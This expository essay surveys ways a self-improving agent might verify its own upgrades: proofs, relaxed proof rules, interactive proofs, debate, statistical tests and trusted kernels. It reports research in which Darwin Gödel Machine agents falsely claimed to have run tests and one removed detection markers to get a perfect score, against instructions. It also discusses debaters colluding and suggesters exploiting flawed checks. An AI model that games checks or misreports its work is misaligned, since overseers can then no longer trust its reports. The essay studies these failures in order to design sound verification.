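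The agent now has no guarantee for any particular night. If the good nights make up less than about 4% of the total, the program does worse on average than the fallback.

A proof about a whole program also stops applying whenever the program changes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system, that covers the exact machine code the processor runs. Any edit to the source code can shift instructions and addresses throughout the machine code. Human proof engineers would hardly tolerate redoing the proofs after every such change, but an AI agent repaired all of them within several hours each time. It also built tools to make later repairs easier. Repairs that take several hours are manageable for a controller that changes once a month, but they would use up much of its proof budget if it changed every evening.

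### Allowing a small shortfall

The designers could instead weaken the inequality to

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)) − ε

for some small ε. If a program can approximate EU to any accuracy, with proofs of its error bounds, every good action then has a proof, including those that exactly tie with the fallback. Refusing ties cost nothing, though, so the gain here is small.

The larger gain is that proofs can be shorter, because they can use coarser estimates. To justify an action that beats the fallback by g, the agent needs estimates accurate to g/4 under the original rule and to (g + ε)/4 under the relaxed one. For g = 0.001 and ε = 0.009, the estimates can be ten times coarser. When g is 0.30, as for the half-open gate, the same ε makes almost no difference.

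Shortfalls of 0.001 per decision can add up to 1 over 1,000 decisions. If each night has its own utility between 0 and 1, that total is the value of one perfect night in 1,000, which most designers would accept. But if EU covers the agent's whole future on a scale from 0 to 1, a shortfall of 1 is the most the agent can lose. With discounting that makes each decision count 0.99 times as much as the one before, the total shortfall is at most 0.001/(1 − 0.99), or 0.1.

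Upgrades need particular care when the fallback is to keep the current program, because each accepted program becomes the standard for the next. A thousand upgrades could each pass while the agent got steadily worse. Comparing every upgrade with the same fixed policy prevents this, since no accepted program can then be more than 0.001 below that policy. Another remedy is to cap the total allowance at 0.01, however long the agent runs, by giving the k-th decision 0.01/(k(k + 1)). The first decision gets 0.005, but the hundredth gets only about a millionth, so the relaxation soon stops helping.

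### Accepting well-supported assumptions

Some useful facts have strong support but no proof, such as the security of common encryption or the consistency of T. If the designers add them to T as axioms, the agent can approve every plan that depends on them. Some proofs that would otherwise be far too long to complete also take only a page.

The guarantee then holds only if all the axioms are true. With 100 added axioms, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10%. A false axiom can also affect what T proves about unrelated subjects. If "nobody can break the gate's encryption" contradicts the rest of T, then T proves every sentence, including false claims about gate settings unrelated to encryption. A powerful suggester might find the contradiction, so the designers shouldn't let it choose the axioms either.

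It is safer to give the assumption a probability in the world model. Suppose the encryption holds with 99% probability, and a plan gains 0.30 if it holds and loses 0.60 if it fails. The expected gain is 0.297 − 0.006 = 0.291, so the agent can prove that the plan is good without assuming that the encryption is perfect. If the assumption turns out to be false, it harms only the plans that relied on it.

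This works well for physical facts, such as whether someone has stolen the key, but less well for mathematical ones. In set theory, a statement about prime numbers is either true or false, so a definition of EU can't treat it as 99% likely without a further theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

### Questioning the suggester

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the suggester a series of questions, some of them random, instead of reading a written proof. This lets a weak verifier check claims whose proofs would be too long for it to read.

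One method, called the sum-check protocol, suits EU because EU is a sum over possible outcomes. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts determine the storm, which gives about a billion storms, and a formula built from additions and multiplications gives the utility of a gate schedule in each. The suggester adds up all billion values and claims a total. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It asks for a formula that contains only the first fact, with the other 29 already summed out. It checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
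2. It replaces the first fact with a random number and asks the suggester to justify the formula's value there, in the same way, using the second fact.
3. After 30 rounds, every fact has a number, and the verifier evaluates the original utility formula once at those numbers.

If the total is wrong, the suggester has to send a wrong formula in some round to pass the check. Two different formulas of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so testing at a random number almost always reveals the difference. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance of accepting a false total is below one in 10¹⁵. The agent gives up certainty, but hardware faults are a greater concern than this chance of error. The guarantee holds only if the suggester cannot predict the random numbers.

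In principle, the same method covers the claim that no combination of 200 upstream valves floods the town, which may have no short written proof. Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the suggester would still have to sum over 10⁶⁰ combinations, which no computer can do. Interactive proofs reduce the verifier's work, but the suggester's work is usually the greater obstacle. Philipp's laptop checker, for example, could handle written proofs of several gigabytes. Interactive proofs help most with claims like the one about a billion storms, where the suggester can do the calculation but the verifier could not repeat it in time.

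Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained neural networks to act as the suggester. One task was to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the equation 3 · 30 − 84 = 6 proves it, because anything that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6. A small network trained on examples of accepted proofs could prove its answer about 60% of the time, and about 96% when its training also included the intermediate steps. A badly trained network fails to prove its answer more often, but it still cannot get the verifier to accept a wrong one.

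Debate uses two provers who try to expose each other's errors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. Suppose one debater claims a schedule's average utility is 0.70. The other points to the group of storms where the claim is wrong, then to a smaller group within it, until the judge needs to check only one storm. The claim doesn't have to be a mathematical formula, so debate could also apply to arguments about people or institutions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses vastly more.

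But debate gives a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof with one prover. The sum-check protocol almost always rejects a false claim, whatever the suggester does, while a debate rejects one only if the opponent finds the flaw and has a reason to point it out. Two copies of the same untrusted suggester might both miss the same flaw, or they might cooperate.

### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. The machine's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, and it also improved on SWE-bench.

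Much of this gain was general skill rather than adaptation to one test. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had never seen Polyglot but scored 28.9% on it, about double the initial agent's score. When both agents ran on a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample and the initial agent solved 19.0%.

In the best agent's line of descent, two versions scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the line at the first of them. This isn't quite an argument against requiring proofs, because a suggester can explore worse versions in isolation and submit only the final one.

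The system also gamed one of its checks. When a conversation grew very long, the underlying model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text instead of using the tool, and so reported passing tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this. Markers recorded each real use of a tool, and a hidden function searched the model's text for imitation markers. One agent reduced the problem without gaming the check and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite explicit instructions not to. It still made false reports, but the function could no longer detect them. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see the function.

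### What the successors found

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, because an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. Real systems can only estimate the measure from a limited number of tests, so they have no such guarantee.

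In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the system's median score rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because it learned the required answer format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0, and a version that humans had adapted to the task reached 0.59, which was not significantly lower than 0.71.

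The researchers then moved the evolved procedure to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds it produced agents that scored 0.63, while the initial procedure made no progress. An upgrade like this is valuable for what it will discover later, but Soares's proofs count only the successor's fallback. So here tests recover power that proofs are especially likely to lose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the scoring method outside the system's reach in their main experiments. They note that a system can still game its training score even when the final test tasks are hidden.

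A fixed test also limits how far the system can improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve too. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period while it grades the agents. At the end of the period, a challenger replaces it by doing better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on that set, a replacement can be worse than its predecessor by at most 2η. Like the shortfalls in EU, these errors can add up. If accuracy is measured with new errors of up to 0.01 at each of ten replacements, it could fall by as much as 0.20.

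On DeepSWE, a collection of long software tasks, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. Results can depend heavily on the evaluator. In experiments on writing scientific papers, four AI reviewers accepted between 1% and 64% of papers by the same AI writer. One reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The corrected reviewer treated both kinds about equally and was right 80% of the time, though it was less accurate overall than the lenient reviewer.

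In a plain-language account of the project, Iacob and colleagues call improvement the easy half of the problem and evaluation the hard half. They add that the known answers keep the evaluators from drifting but also limit them to what can be measured against those answers.

### Tests with a limit on total error

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires statistical evidence that a change improves a stated score, and limits the chance of ever accepting one that doesn't to at most δ. On the k-th attempt, the chance of wrongly accepting a change may be at most δ/(k(k + 1)). These limits add up to δ over all k, so the guarantee holds for any number of attempts, even if earlier results influence later proposals.

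The suggester may choose a candidate by any method, but the agent must then test it on fresh examples, so that a candidate that did well by chance has no advantage. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusted how it calculated areas under curves. When the program relied on a quick screen of eight tests, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. That figure includes changes with no effect, which a target theorem with ≥ would allow.

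Their formula also gives the number of comparisons the stricter test needs. With δ = 5% and a 90% chance of accepting a true improvement of 0.1, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough on the first attempt and about 5,000 on the hundredth. An improvement of 0.01 takes 100 times as many in each case, so this agent will miss small improvements unless it can run that many comparisons.

The guarantee covers only the stated score, on the kind of examples the agent drew for the test. Unlike a Gödel machine's target theorem, it doesn't compare everything the agent would do after the change with everything it would have done otherwise. The agent must also be unable to alter the code that runs the test.

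### Expected utility without proofs

An agent could also install a successor whenever it expects the successor to do better. It would then accept the earlier upgrade, which had an 80% chance of being installed correctly and which the agent that demanded proofs had to refuse. But if it estimates the successor's value at 0.90 and the true value is 0.10, the upgrade is worth only 0.12, compared with 0.45 for the old fallback, and no rule stops the agent from installing it.

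Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle does not apply directly to an agent that reasons probabilistically. Demski and colleagues asked when such an agent would want to keep its way of making decisions. They used updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation.

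Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all observations at once. They assume a fair environment, where utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. For every plan that includes a self-modification, there is then an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a decision it can't foresee.

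A second agent chooses each response separately. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of the first time, and gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red looks better each time. The theorem for this agent therefore needs stronger assumptions:

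- Modifying a later response is worth exactly as much as only pretending to modify it and then giving that response anyway.
- Each modification changes a single response and can't force further modifications.
- The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule.
- Its separate choices don't conflict, as they do with the buttons.
- It expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option, even before it knows what that option is.

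Demski and colleagues call the last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe the results as mathematical sketches. The theorems are only about stability, so an agent with poor estimates could satisfy them and keep making poor choices. The model also leaves out upgrades that make an agent better at searching.

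To make the agents more realistic, Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and refines them over time. The probabilities work like prices in a market that no quick betting strategy can exploit without limit. A designer would need this kind of theory to call an unproved theorem 99% likely. An early result showed that such an agent can learn to trust its own choices over those of another program, but only for a fixed number of steps and only if it can work out in advance what the other program would do.

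*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* instead looks one step ahead. It assumes that the environment is fair, that "I take some action" has the same expected utility as the action the agent actually takes, and that the agent can copy the next move of any rival program. Finally, it assumes that the agent's present expectations agree with what it expects its future self to believe, even supposing some further fact is true. The author calls this last assumption false in general but plausible in the special case the proof needs. A commenter objected that logical inductors don't become certain of every true sentence. The author replied that the proof needs only facts the agent will soon learn, but later became less confident of the assumption. The proof also relies on exact equalities that logical inductors only approach over time, and the author didn't know how the agent would handle the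 procrastination paradox.

### What the suggester selects for

The best argument for keeping proofs is that an untrusted suggester searches for whatever passes the check. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a real improvement, and a test passes every real improvement and 1% of the others. Of 1,000 candidates, about 11 pass, and about ten of those are mistakes. A sound proof checker never passes a false target theorem, however many candidates the suggester tries.

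Fresh tests remove mistakes due to luck, but not those due to a flaw in the test. The agent that deleted the markers would have passed any number of fresh examples. It also scored higher than the honest agent, so a rule that kept the highest scorer would have picked the wrong agent. A more powerful suggester is better at finding such flaws, which makes the problem worse.

The reply is that a strict check on a wrong world model has the same weakness, since a suggester can search for actions that the model overrates. Tests have the advantage that they can involve the real world. If storms come on 10% of nights and the model's figure is 50%, weather records from 100 nights would clearly expose the error, because the rate estimated from them would have a standard error of about 0.03.

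Which check is better therefore depends on where the errors are likely to be. Tests are good at measuring average results under ordinary conditions but poor at ruling out rare disasters. Even if the chance of a flood is 0.1% each night, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 nights, or more than eight years, will pass without one. A proof can establish a limit that low on the risk in a few lines if its assumptions about the river are sound. The reservoir's designers could reasonably demand a proof that the risk of a flood stays low and settle for tests of how much water a plan saves.

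### A small kernel around a changing system

Amin proposes letting a system change any part of itself, as long as each change passes through a small trusted kernel. The kernel can require a formal proof, as in Amin's interpreter, or weaker evidence, such as a record of the change running safely in isolation. The designers choose a rule for each change to satisfy, so that any series of accepted changes has some lasting property.

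Under the interpreter's rule, each change must preserve the language's existing behaviour. If every step does this, so does any series of steps. The system never has to prove that its successors' proofs will be reliable, because the same kernel checks each change. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but the rule also blocks useful changes. If a controller opens a gate too late in storms, correcting the fault changes existing behaviour, so the kernel would have to reject the correction. A better rule would forbid only harmful changes, but someone would have to define harm formally.

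Amin's design also allows changes to the rules themselves, through a further gate one level up. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can't work together, and how to reason about systems that repeatedly change their own rules.

Other recent systems protect the kernel but use it to run tests. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent may edit its own code, but the kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the kernel's files. The kernel scores each solution in a separate sandbox and sets aside suspiciously large gains for review. Protecting the kernel doesn't make up for faulty tests, and two of the tests written by the human operators had flaws that an agent could exploit for a full round before anyone fixed them.

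In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents may rewrite their own tools and search methods without proving that the changes are improvements. But a theorem counts as solved only if the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, so an agent gains nothing by reporting false successes. The first agent makes a single attempt at each proof, so any better strategy has to come from the agents' own changes.

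These agents are a working example of a suggester that rewrites itself without approval while the verifier stays fixed.
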